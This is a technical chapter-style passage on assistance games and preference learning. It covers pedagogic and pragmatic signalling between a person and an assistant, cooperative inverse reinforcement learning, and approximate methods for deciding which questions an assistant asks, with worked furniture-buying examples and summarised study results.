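In the problems so far, the probability of each comment could depend on what the agent had done, but not on how it planned to use the comment. But an owner who knows that the assistant is learning from him may choose his behaviour to influence its next purchase. The feedback process then depends on how the assistant will respond, so the owner's policy and the assistant's must be calculated together.

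### A small sacrifice that informs the assistant

Suppose the owner buys a chair himself, and the assistant sees the chair and then buys a table. They can't talk in between. The owner is equally likely to want a plain or an ornate table, and the right table is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. If he wants a plain table, a plain chair is worth 5 to him and an ornate chair 0. If he wants an ornate table, a plain chair is still worth slightly more than an ornate one, 3 against 2, because it is more comfortable.

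An owner who thought only about chairs would always buy the plain one. The assistant would learn nothing, and the table would be worth 0 on average. If he instead buys the ornate chair when he wants an ornate table, he gives up 1 on the chair, but the assistant can then buy the right table every time.

A *decision rule* states which chair he buys for each taste. There are four.

| Chair if he wants a plain table | Chair if he wants an ornate table | What the assistant can infer from a plain chair | Expected utility |
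|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | Nothing | 4 |
| Plain | Ornate | He wants a plain table | 13.5 |
| Ornate | Plain | He wants an ornate table | 11.5 |
| Ornate | Ornate | (He never buys one) | 1 |

The meaning of a plain chair depends on the owner's whole rule, including what he would have bought if his taste had been different. The third rule is worse than the second, but it is also stable. Once the assistant interprets chairs by that rule, an owner who wants a plain table gets 10 by buying an ornate chair and −5 by buying a plain one, so he has no reason to change. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that several such stable pairs of policies can exist. If the owner follows the second rule and the assistant assumes the third, every table is wrong and the expected utility is −6.5.

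Researchers call a person *pedagogic* if he chooses actions partly to inform the assistant, and *literal* if he acts as though he were alone. An assistant is *pragmatic* if it interprets the person's actions as deliberate signals, and literal if it does not.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example of the same kind of sacrifice in their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If $\theta=0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person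 therefore gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Under the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. A literal person would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly one half.

### One planner for both players

To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a single planner that sees everything the person and the assistant both see, but not the person's utility function. At each step, the planner gives the assistant an action and the person a decision rule that maps his utility function to an action. The planner then sees what the person does and updates its belief about his utility function.

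This turns the game into a POMDP for one agent. Cooperative problems in which each player has private observations are much harder in general, because the planner must keep track of everything each player might have seen privately. Here the only private information is the utility function, which the person learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the physical state and the assistant's current belief.

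The difficulty is the number of decision rules. If the person has $|A_H|$ actions, the assistant has $|A_R|$, and there are $|\Theta|$ possible utility functions, then the planner chooses at every step among

$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|}\times|A_R|$$

combinations. With five actions each and ten utility functions, that is about 49 million. Each further utility function multiplies the number by five, because the rule has to specify what the person would do in one more case.

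Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the planner is unrealistic, since nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy. The best pair of policies therefore gives the most that the person and the agent could achieve if they had coordinated perfectly beforehand.

### Working out the person's reply during planning

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the decision rules from the planner's choices. Backward induction starts from the last step, so when it reaches an earlier step, it has already listed the plans the assistant might follow afterwards. The person's best action is easy to calculate for each plan because he knows his own utility function.

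Let $\sigma$ be a plan in which the assistant takes action $a^R$ now and continues with plan $v(a^H)$ if the person does $a^H$. Its value in physical state $s$, under utility function $\theta$, is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=R(s,\theta)+\gamma\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The maximum replaces the search through decision rules.

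In the chair example, the assistant has four plans. If it plans to match the table to the chair, an owner who wants a plain table compares $5+10$ with $0-10$ and buys the plain chair, while an owner who wants an ornate table compares $3-10$ with $2+10$ and buys the ornate one. This plan is worth $(15+12)/2=13.5$. Buying the opposite kind of table is worth 11.5, and ignoring the chair is worth 4, so matching is best. The teaching rule follows from this calculation, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

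Malik and colleagues prove that the new update preserves the optimum and reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of about $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$. They tested it on a kitchen game in which a person and a robot prepare a meal and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and two recipes, the running time fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.07. With three recipes, it fell from 395 seconds to 0.11, or about 3,500 times faster. With four or more, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.3 seconds for six. These were large gains in 2018, though the new method was solving very small problems exactly.

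The update doesn't reduce the number of the assistant's own plans, which grows quickly with the horizon. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* derived a similar recursion a year earlier and noted that the remaining planning problem is still PSPACE-complete.

The update also works for people who make mistakes. An average over the person's actions replaces the maximum, and the probability of each action depends on how good it would be given the assistant's plan. The person still responds to the assistant, but the designer has to know how the person's mistakes depend on the values of the actions.

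In one kitchen, the recipes were a sandwich and a soup that shared some ingredients. Under the optimal policies, a person who wanted soup added tomatoes, and a person who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a turn. Waiting wasted a move, but it let the robot infer that the person did not want soup. In kitchens with three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while a literal person and a literal robot failed up to half the time.

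### Developing a code over many rounds

All of this assumes that the two players somehow arrive at the same pair of policies. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask whether they can learn to do so through repeated play. Their game has $T$ rounds. In each, the person sees his current preference and acts, the assistant sees only his action and responds, and both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins.

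With $N$ preferences, $M_H$ actions for the person and $M_A$ for the assistant, the number of joint policies is

$$M_H^{\,N}\times M_A^{\,M_H}.$$

With ten preferences, and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching them all by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs one of the person's actions with the assistant's response to it, and the menu has at most one item for each of the person's actions. The person picks the item with the highest reward for his current preference, so the menu's value for that preference is the value of its best item.

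Menus valued in this way have diminishing returns. Suppose an owner abroad can send one of two postcards, and the assistant responds to each by buying one kind of table. The owner has one of six equally likely tastes. A round table suits tastes 1 to 4, a long table suits 1, 2 and 5, and a folding table suits 3, 4 and 6. The long table adds three tastes to an empty menu but only taste 5 to a menu with the round table, which already serves tastes 1 and 2. A function is *submodular* if adding an item to a menu never increases its value by more than adding the same item to a smaller menu contained in it.

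A method that always adds the item with the largest gain would put the round table on the menu first and end up serving five of the six tastes. The best menu, which has the long and folding tables, serves all six.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm first lets items be partly on the menu, with weights between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights step by step to raise a smooth upper estimate of the menu's value, then draws a menu at random according to the weights. This draw loses some of the estimated value. Suppose there are $k$ postcards and each gives weight $1/k$ to the only table that suits a certain taste. The weights add up to 1, so the estimate counts that taste as fully served. If the assistant draws a table for each postcard independently, it leaves the right one off the menu with probability $(1-1/k)^k$, which is 0.25 for two postcards and rises towards $1/e\approx0.368$ as $k$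 grows. The draw therefore keeps, on average, at least $1-1/e$, or about 63.2%, of the estimated value.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP. (RP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never gives a false "yes" and, when the true answer is "yes", gives it with at least some constant probability. Few computer scientists expect RP to equal NP.) The proof uses the *maximum coverage* problem, which is to choose $k$ sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Tastes are the elements, each table is the set of tastes it suits, and the $k$ postcards have value only as signals. Feige proved in 1998, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recount, that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some $k$ sets together contain every element from cases where no $k$ sets contain more than a fraction just above $1-1/e$.

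The result already holds for a single round with a known prior and a perfectly cooperative person. If the person's rule is known, the assistant can quickly find the best table for each postcard by averaging over its belief. If the menu is known, the person can pick from it. Only choosing the code is hard. The update of Malik and colleagues does not avoid this difficulty, because it still has to compare the assistant's plans, and there are $M_A^{M_H}$ possible menus.

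In the repeated game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure regret against 63.2% of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. If that policy would have earned $B$ over all the rounds, and the two players actually earned $G$, their regret is

$$\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)B-G.$$

The person privately runs the menu algorithm on the preferences he has seen and plays his half of the result. The assistant has no access to the menu, so it learns by trial and error, keeping a separate record for each of his actions of how its responses have turned out. It has to learn again whenever he changes menus. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore use a version of the menu algorithm that changes menus only about $\sqrt T$ times. An assistant that faces $p$ changes loses reward of order $\sqrt{Tp}$, so with $p$ about $\sqrt T$, regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms.

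The regret falls to order $T^{1/2}$ if the person and the agent agree on a code beforehand. When the person changes menus, he plays a secret random string of actions as an alert, then encodes the new menu in his next actions. If each has four actions and play lasts a million rounds, the alert takes 20 rounds and the menu takes 4, and the chance that ordinary play ever matches the alert is at most one in a million. No algorithm can improve on $T^{1/2}$ by more than logarithmic factors. To make the average shortfall per round ten times smaller, the first method needs about 10,000 times as many rounds, while this one needs about 100 times as many.

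These guarantees are about algorithms, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues did not test them with people. The person has the harder task, since he must optimise over menus and, in the faster version, send coded strings. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, which it can't do if it learns only from comments. If the preferences could react to earlier play, then in some games with two human actions and at least three preferences, any learning algorithm would lose at least a sixth of a point per round compared with the best joint policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, as in the furnished house.

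### Teaching in a single step

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* looks for games in which a good code is easy to find. In its test case, two players finish a block structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more, with the person going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

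A literal person who wants shape A puts a block at the side, and one who wants shape B is equally likely to start with either position. If the robot gives shape A a prior probability $b$ and assumes a literal person, then after a block at the side it believes in shape A with probability

$$\frac{b}{b+\frac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b=0.25$ this is 0.4, so the robot still puts its own block on top and builds shape B. If the person put a block on top, the robot would become certain of shape B. The person therefore has no way to get shape A.

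The paper's method adds another round of reasoning. It first works out what a literal person would do, then how a slightly noisy literal robot would respond, and then what a person who expects that response would do. Such a person puts a block at the side for shape A and on top for shape B. The actual robot assumes it is working with this kind of person, so one block is enough to make it certain of the shape. The person gives up nothing by teaching this way, because a block on top is as good a start for shape B as a block at the side.

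The general theorem requires two conditions. The teaching person's best actions for different goals must not overlap, and none of these actions may reduce the utility the two could have achieved if the robot had known the goal from the start. If both conditions hold and both players choose almost without error, the resulting policies are optimal for the whole game, since no pair can do better than one in which both players already know the goal. The algorithm checks both conditions, and its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions of each player. The chair example fails the second condition because the ornate chair lowers utility by 1.

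The person also has to choose very precisely. His reason to prefer the top position for shape B comes entirely from the imagined robot's occasional mistakes. With $b=0.25$ and the noise level used in most of the paper's plots, the preference is worth 0.56. If the robot's noise parameter rises from 1 to 10, which makes its choices more precise, the preference is worth only 0.036, and a person who made ordinary mistakes would hardly act on it. The tests had no human participants and consist of beliefs calculated for this one pair of shapes over a range of priors and noise levels.

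### Whether to expect a teacher

A designer can't usually tell in advance whether people will teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game where both players have the same payoff, the literal assumption is the safer one to get wrong. A short argument covers a teacher who plays his best reply to a literal assistant. If $U$ is the expected utility of a pair, with the person listed first, then

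$$U(\text{teaching},\text{literal})\;\ge\;U(\text{literal},\text{literal})\;\ge\;U(\text{literal},\text{pragmatic}).$$

The first inequality holds because the teacher chooses his best reply, and the second because the literal assistant chooses its best reply. Milli and Dragan report that experiments with human data agreed with the theory and showed how sensitive the pragmatic assumption is.

The block game shows how much is at stake. With $b=0.25$, the expected rewards are as follows.

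| | Literal person | Teaching person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.25 | 2 |

A pragmatic robot working with a literal person sometimes builds shape A because he happened to start shape B at the side. It still does better on average than a literal robot if the probability that he is teaching exceeds 1/3. With $b=0.1$, that probability would have to exceed 0.78. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues, in reply to Milli and Dragan, that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome even if its model of him is wrong. This is true of shape A, which a literal robot would never build at these priors, but the person sometimes gets A when he wanted B.

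In simulations by Malik and colleagues, the person's behaviour mattered more than the robot's assumptions. Person-robot pairs made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the simulated person taught, about 70% when the person was literal and exact, and about 40% when the person was literal and noisy. With the literal and exact person, pragmatic robots did no worse than literal ones, so misreading people does not always reduce success.

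*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that people may find it easier to demonstrate a complicated task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, since a teacher must also think about how the robot learns. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people, most with technical backgrounds, cooked with one robot that expected to be taught and one that did not. Ten preferred the robot that expected to be taught, but it was clearly more successful only when there were five recipes, the most in the study. The participants knew which robot was which, yet many said they had behaved much the same with both.

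If people teach in much the same way whatever the robot expects, teaching is a fixed feedback process. A designer can work out in advance how a teacher would behave and include that behaviour in the prior alongside literal behaviour. The assistant then faces the single-agent POMDP of the earlier sections. In the block game, it would follow the 1/3 threshold automatically, and over several games it could learn which kind of person it was working with. It would still misjudge a person who kept changing his signals in response to what the assistant had learned.

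## Shortcuts in planning: best guesses, random draws and one-step look-ahead

Exact planning takes too long in most problems, so an agent usually has to skip part of the calculation. The methods in this section are old and easy to program, and they often do well. But most of them fail on the two-question example, which is small enough that we can see exactly why.

In that example, the right table scores 10, the wrong one scores −10, and each question subtracts 1. Unless stated otherwise, the owner is equally likely to be reliable (right nine times in ten) or inverted (wrong nine times in ten). The Bayes-optimal policy then asks one question about the table and one test question, and scores 4.4 on average.

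### Acting on a best guess

*Certainty equivalence* means planning as if a single estimate were true. The crudest version uses the most probable hypothesis. The agent still updates its belief after each observation, but its plan ignores every other hypothesis and anything it might learn later.

In the example, all four combinations of taste and type have probability 1/4. Suppose the assistant picks one and assumes that the owner wants a plain table and is reliable. A plain table then seems to be worth 10 and a question seems to waste 1, so the assistant orders the table without asking. It is right half the time and earns 0 on average.

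This method can do badly even when there is nothing left to learn. After the complaint about the sofa, the most probable hypothesis was a candid owner who likes ornate furniture. The assistant would therefore buy an ornate table, even if an unwanted one would be so bad that buying none was better. The most probable pair may also not contain the most probable taste. If the assistant assigns probability 0.4 to plain and candid, 0.3 to ornate and candid, and 0.3 to ornate and contrary, it buys plain furniture although the owner prefers ornate with probability 0.6.

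An agent can avoid both mistakes by averaging utility over its whole belief and taking the action with the highest average, still without planning to learn. As the small cases showed, this is enough if the agent's actions affect neither the feedback it will get nor what it can do later. In the two-question example, every table averages 0 and every question averages −1, so the assistant again earns 0.

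The assistant should not average the feedback processes as well, because it would then plan as if the owner answered at random, and no test could make random answers useful.

### Assuming that the uncertainty will vanish

A method called QMDP averages over the belief for the present step, but values the future as if the agent will learn the hidden state immediately afterwards:

$$Q(b,a)=\sum_x b(x)\,Q^*(x,a).$$

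Here $Q^*(x,a)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then acting optimally with full knowledge. The agent needs only an ordinary plan for each hypothesis. Because knowing the truth can't reduce the best attainable utility, QMDP's estimate of an action's value is never too low.

In the example, QMDP values either question at $10-1=9$ and any order at 0, so the assistant asks a question. After the answer, QMDP values both questions at 9 again, so the assistant always asks twice, with no basis for choosing between the two kinds of question. If it breaks ties at random, half the time it asks one of each and earns 4.4, and half the time it asks the same kind twice and earns −2, for an average of 1.2.

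The assistant asks only because asking delays the order, and QMDP assumes the assistant will know the truth by then. If it could also wait a turn without penalty, QMDP would give waiting a value of 10. The assistant would wait twice and then order without having learned anything, for an average payoff of 0. If each question reduced the payoff by 5, the assistant would still ask two and lose 6.8 on average, although the best policy would ask none.

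QMDP is exact if the agent learns the truth right after its next action. It is also reasonable when evidence arrives whatever the agent does, as when the owner comments on every delivery, because its only error is then that it assumes the uncertainty will disappear too soon. It is unsafe when the agent has to give something up to get information.

### Drawing a hypothesis at random

In 1933 Thompson considered how to compare two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He suggested that if the first drug is better with probability $P$, a proportion $P$ of the next patients should get it (Ortega and Braun, 2013, *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*). That way, an early run of bad luck would not permanently rule out a good drug.

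*Thompson sampling*, or posterior sampling, extends this idea to whole policies. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then updates its belief and draws again. Each draw uses the whole belief, but the agent plans as if the drawn hypothesis were certain. Ortega and Braun argue that this may be a principled way to act when the agent is unsure which policy is best, not just a convenient heuristic.

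In the example, the assistant might draw an owner who wants an ornate table and is inverted. It would then order an ornate table at once. Whichever hypothesis it draws, it acts as though it knew the owner's taste, so it never asks a question, and it earns 0 on average. An agent that plans by random draws tries only actions that are best under some hypothesis. Asking lowers utility, so it is never best for an agent that already knows the answer.

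Thompson sampling has good regret bounds when acting is informative. Suppose an agent uses it to choose repeatedly among $K$ independent options, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and sees the payoff of each choice. Its regret is how much less it earns than it would by always choosing the best option. Standard theorems show that its expected regret after $T$ choices is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring logarithms, so the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

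We can infer little from the bound about any single choice, and it does not guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy over a short horizon. It also requires the agent to see the payoffs. Suppose the assistant books a table for the same owner every week and hears nothing unless it asks. If it uses Thompson sampling, it never asks, so its belief never changes and its regret grows by 10 every week. Irreversible actions are also a problem, and the usual theorems for longer tasks assume that the agent starts afresh at regular intervals.

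An agent can also draw several hypotheses and look for one policy that does well on average across them. The method considers only policies that depend on the current state, and recalculates the policy as the belief changes. Dimitrakakis tested this in 2011 on the chain task, in which the agent can settle for a small reward nearby and miss a larger one at the far end of a row of states. The agent saw its rewards but did not know how the environment worked. The results are total rewards over 1,000 steps, averaged over 10,000 runs.

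| Method | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Act on the averaged model | 3,287 |
| One draw (Thompson sampling) | 3,166 |
| Eight draws | 3,358 |
| Sixteen draws | 3,376 |

With the averaged model, the agent often got stuck in an inferior routine, while with a single draw it explored too much. But when Dimitrakakis discounted later rewards, the single draw scored higher than the averaged model (28.5 to 26.6), so which does better depends on the objective.

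He also proved that such a policy is close to Bayes-optimal if the agent's belief will hardly change. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ per step, the discount factor is $\gamma$ and the belief changes by at most $\varepsilon$ (the sum of the changes in all the probabilities), the loss is at most $\varepsilon r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.95$ and $r_{\max}=1$, a change of only 0.01 allows a loss of 4 out of a possible 20, so the guarantee is useful only for an agent that has almost finished learning.

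Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, applied the QMDP calculation to drawn hypotheses. The agent found the best value of each action under each draw, averaged each action's values across the draws and took the action with the highest average. On four standard tasks, with 1,000 runs each, the rewards from this optimistic method and the 2011 method were within half a percent of each other. In River Swim, where an agent must swim upstream to reach the larger reward, they earned 628 and 625. An established method that assumes the most favourable plausible environment earned 314. Using a single draw was always worse than using several.

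A faster method in the same paper draws one hypothesis at a time and slightly adjusts a running estimate of the values after each draw. It scored 602 on River Swim using 69 seconds of computing time, while the optimistic method used 2,329 seconds. In all these tasks, the agent learned about its environment by moving through it and saw the rewards it was meant to maximise. QMDP's good results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work for an assistant that must give up some reward to ask questions.

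### Looking one question ahead

An agent can plan to learn but consider only the next answer. Let $U(b,a)$ be the average utility, under belief $b$, of stopping and taking action $a$. The *one-step value of information* of a question $q$ is

$$\sum_o P(o\mid b,q)\,\max_a U(b^{o},a)\;-\;\max_a U(b,a),$$

where $b^{o}$ is the belief after answer $o$. The agent asks the question with the largest value after subtracting its cost, provided the difference is positive. It repeats the calculation after each answer, but never considers how one answer could make another more useful.

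With equally likely types, neither question has any value alone, as shown earlier, so the assistant asks nothing and earns 0.

But if the owner is reliable with probability 0.8, the question about the table is worth 4.8. Once he has answered, the test question is worth another 1.6. Both values exceed the cost, so the assistant earns the optimal 4.4 without ever having planned the pair. It also succeeds at every probability of reliability between 0.5625 and 0.8375. Just above one half, an answer about the table has some value, but less than its cost, so the assistant never begins. (The same happens just below one half, by symmetry.)

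In this example the method fails only because it stops asking questions too soon. An assistant that had to use both its questions would pick the first at random, find that a question of the other kind was now worth 6.4, and earn 4.4. Requiring the assistant to use all its questions would not always help, though. If three answers were useful only in combination, it would choose the first two at random, and with many possible questions it would rarely pick the right ones. Planning two questions ahead solves this example, but with $n$ possible questions there are about $n^2$ ordered pairs to evaluate.

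One-step value of information is exact if the agent can ask only one question before acting. With more questions, it is fairly safe if each useful answer has some value by itself and later answers add less.

### Counting bits

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whether or not it changes the agent's decision. A *bit* is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. In general, something that is true with probability $p$ has uncertainty, or *entropy*,

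$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Before either question, the assistant gives each possible answer probability one half, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Even if it knew the owner's taste and type, $H(0.9)=0.47$ bits would remain, because he makes mistakes. The answer therefore provides $1-0.47=0.53$ bits about the full hypothesis.

After one question about the table, asking it again would gain only 0.21 bits, while the test question would still gain 0.53. The assistant therefore asks each question once and earns 4.4. If it counts only information about the owner's taste, each question would initially gain 0 bits, so it asks neither. Greedy information gain about the full hypothesis succeeds because information about the owner's type counts as a gain in itself.

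The same feature can make the assistant waste questions. Suppose the hypothesis also includes whether the owner prefers red or white wine, and he always answers questions about wine correctly. Asking about wine gains a full bit, so the assistant does that first. Its one remaining question is worthless alone, and it ends with −2.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give an extreme case with error-free answers. There are $n$ equally likely hypotheses and $n$ questions, each answered "yes" under exactly one hypothesis. The agent only needs to know whether the last hypothesis is true, which one question would settle. But all $n$ questions are equally informative about which hypothesis is true, so a greedy agent may ask them in order, about $n/2$ on average. They also show that counting only information relevant to the decision can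 be almost as wasteful, because some answers help only in combination.

The table below shows the results for the two-question example. The second results column uses the original prior, under which the owner is reliable with probability 0.8. The information-gain rows assume that the assistant keeps asking questions as long as any of them is informative.

| Method | What it leaves out | Types equally likely | Reliable with probability 0.8 |
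|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis | Every other hypothesis | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged utility | Future learning | 0 | 0 |
| QMDP, ties broken at random | Any uncertainty after the next step | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Thompson sampling | Uncertainty, once it has drawn | 0 | 0 |
| One-step value of information | Combinations of answers | 0 | 4.4 |
| Information gain, full hypothesis | What the information is worth | 4.4 | 4.4 |
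| Information gain, taste only | Combinations of answers, and what the information is worth | 0 | 4.4 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | Nothing | 4.4 | 4.4 |

An agent that values questions by the bits of information they yield also needs a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, express each question's cost in the same units as information and stop when no question would yield more than it costs. They present a theorem that this stopping rule is optimal. The theorem holds if the agent chooses all its questions in advance, but it can't hold in general when later questions can depend on earlier answers.

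For example, suppose an owner wants one of 200 rugs, which come in 100 colours with two patterns each. Asking for the colour gains 6.64 bits and costs 6.7. Asking whether he wants one particular rug gains about 0.05 bits and costs 0.1. Each question costs more than it gains, so the one-step rule stops at once. But asking for the colour and then about one of the two rugs in that colour gains 7.64 bits at a total cost of 6.8.

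### When greedy questioning has a guarantee

Greedy choice works well when answers have diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend this idea, familiar from the tables on a menu in the previous section, to agents that see each result before choosing again. Let $f(A,\theta)$ be the benefit of having asked the set of questions $A$ when $\theta$ is true. After a history of answers $h$, the expected benefit of one more question $q$ is

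$$\Delta(q\mid h)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(A\cup\{q\},\theta)-f(A,\theta)\mid h\big].$$

The benefit is *adaptive submodular* if $\Delta(q\mid h)\ge\Delta(q\mid h')$ whenever $h'$ contains all the answers in $h$, that is, if further answers never make a question more useful.

If further questions also never reduce the expected benefit, an agent that always picks the question with the largest $\Delta$ achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best policy could achieve with the same number of questions. Golovin and Krause add that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general. They illustrate the condition with sensors that may fail when installed. The more working sensors there already are, the less new ground another one covers.

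The two-question example violates the condition. If benefit means the improvement in the order's expected utility, the question about the table has $\Delta=0$ at the start and $\Delta=6.4$ after a test answer. Greedy choice may still succeed in such problems, as it did at the 0.8 prior, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Golovin and Krause prove that problems without the condition can be extremely hard to approximate.

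Information about the full hypothesis also violates the condition, even though it led to the right questions. The theorem requires that the expected gain from a question never rise after any particular answer. After the owner says "plain" once, asking again about the table would gain 0.21 bits. If he then says "ornate", the two answers cancel, and asking a third time would gain 0.53 bits. The average gain still falls, from 0.21 bits for the second question to 0.12 for the third, because contradictory answers are uncommon. Bıyık and colleagues therefore say that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular, and that their method has no performance guarantee.

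Golovin and colleagues fixed the problem for error-free answers with the EC² algorithm. It draws a line between every two hypotheses that call for different decisions and weights the line by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. The agent asks the question that cuts the most weight on average per unit of cost.

Suppose a reliable owner is always right and an inverted one always wrong. Four lines then join the two hypotheses in which the owner's taste is plain to the two in which it is ornate. A question of either kind cuts three lines. Repeating it cuts no more, but a question of the other kind cuts the last line, so the algorithm selects one question of each kind. It ignores the owner's taste in wine because the same table is best under hypotheses that differ only in wine.

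Golovin and colleagues prove that the weight of the lines cut is adaptive submodular, and conclude that EC² needs at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times as many questions as the best policy, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. In the error-free example, the bound is about 7.5 questions, and the algorithm needs two. Even this loose bound is uncertain, because it relies on a general theorem from *Adaptive Submodularity* for which Golovin and Krause now give only a bound with a squared logarithm.

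EC² can handle wrong answers by treating each possible pattern of mistakes as a separate hypothesis, but this works fully only if the complete set of answers would identify the right decision. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that with noisy tests, some probability of error usually remains even after the agent has run them all. For example, if an owner is right nine times in ten, no two answers can make the assistant certain of his taste.

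### Experiments on choosing questions

Three studies from 2020 to 2024 tested greedy questioning on robots that had to learn a reward function. They show that the way an agent scores its questions can make a large difference. None of them used a language model to choose the questions, so they are poor evidence about assistants that converse freely.

Bıyık and colleagues had people compare pairs of robot movements. A leading method at the time, *volume removal*, selected questions whose answers the robot could not predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same movement twice is an ideal question by this standard, because both answers are equally likely. Information gain avoids such questions by subtracting the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. In simulations of four tasks, each repeated 100 times, the robot learned faster with information gain every time.

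They then tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people on a physical robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The samples were small, but the results agree with the mathematical argument.

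The robot's model of human error affects which questions seem informative. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) modelled people as choosing each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the option's reward. At $\beta=0$ choices are random, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The robot could ask for a demonstration, ask for a comparison, or show a planned movement and let the person stop it partway. It chose whichever it expected to give the most information about 1,000 candidate reward functions in a grid world.

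The researchers first estimated $\beta$ for each kind of feedback by asking people to pursue goals already specified to the robot. These tasks work like the test question about the paintings, except that the designer scheduled them in advance. The robot then treated the estimate as exact, so it was Bayesian about the reward function but used certainty equivalence for the feedback process.

In simulation, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when $\beta$ was low but less informative when it was high. A robot with the wrong $\beta$ could therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback as well as misread what it got. Ghosal and colleagues ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations and helped especially when the robot chose the kind of feedback. It made little difference for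 comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. However, the model can't represent an inverted owner, because $\beta$ can't be negative. The best fit for such an owner is $\beta=0$, so the robot would ignore his answers when it could have reversed them.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) presents a way for a robot to avoid wasted questions. For each possible answer to a question, the robot draws two reward functions from the belief it would hold after that answer and measures how well they agree. It asks the question with the highest expected agreement. The designer decides what counts as agreement, such as ranking the same movements in the same order, so the robot need not learn details that don't affect its task.

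The researchers tested the method in three experiments in which a robot learns in one setting and acts in another. The first used artificial data in which 10 of 15 features followed a different distribution after training. In the second, a simulated arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers used a different model of arm to evaluate what it had learned. In the third, the method learned standards of good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied them to a philosophy forum. With 50 to 100 runs per experiment, it beat ordinary information gain in all three, by up to 85%. All the answers came from simulated people who chose the better option about 95% of the time, and the robot had the correct model of their errors.

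On the two-question example, this method would also have no basis for choosing its first question. If two draws agree when they favor the same table, they agree with probability one half, both before and after any single answer. But Ellis and colleagues give their robot a fixed number of questions and no option to stop early, so under that rule the assistant would have to ask anyway. After the first question, one of the other kind raises the expected agreement to 0.70, while a repeat leaves it at 0.50. The assistant would therefore ask one of each and earn the full 4.4.

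## Tree search and trained policies: results in simulation and with people

An agent that looks only one question ahead misses questions that are useful together, but considering every possible future takes too long. Tree search is a compromise in which the agent simulates a sample of futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Alternatively, a designer can do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network on many invented problems.

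### Search by simulation

Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced a tree search algorithm called POMCP. Before each real action, it runs many simulations, each of which has four steps:

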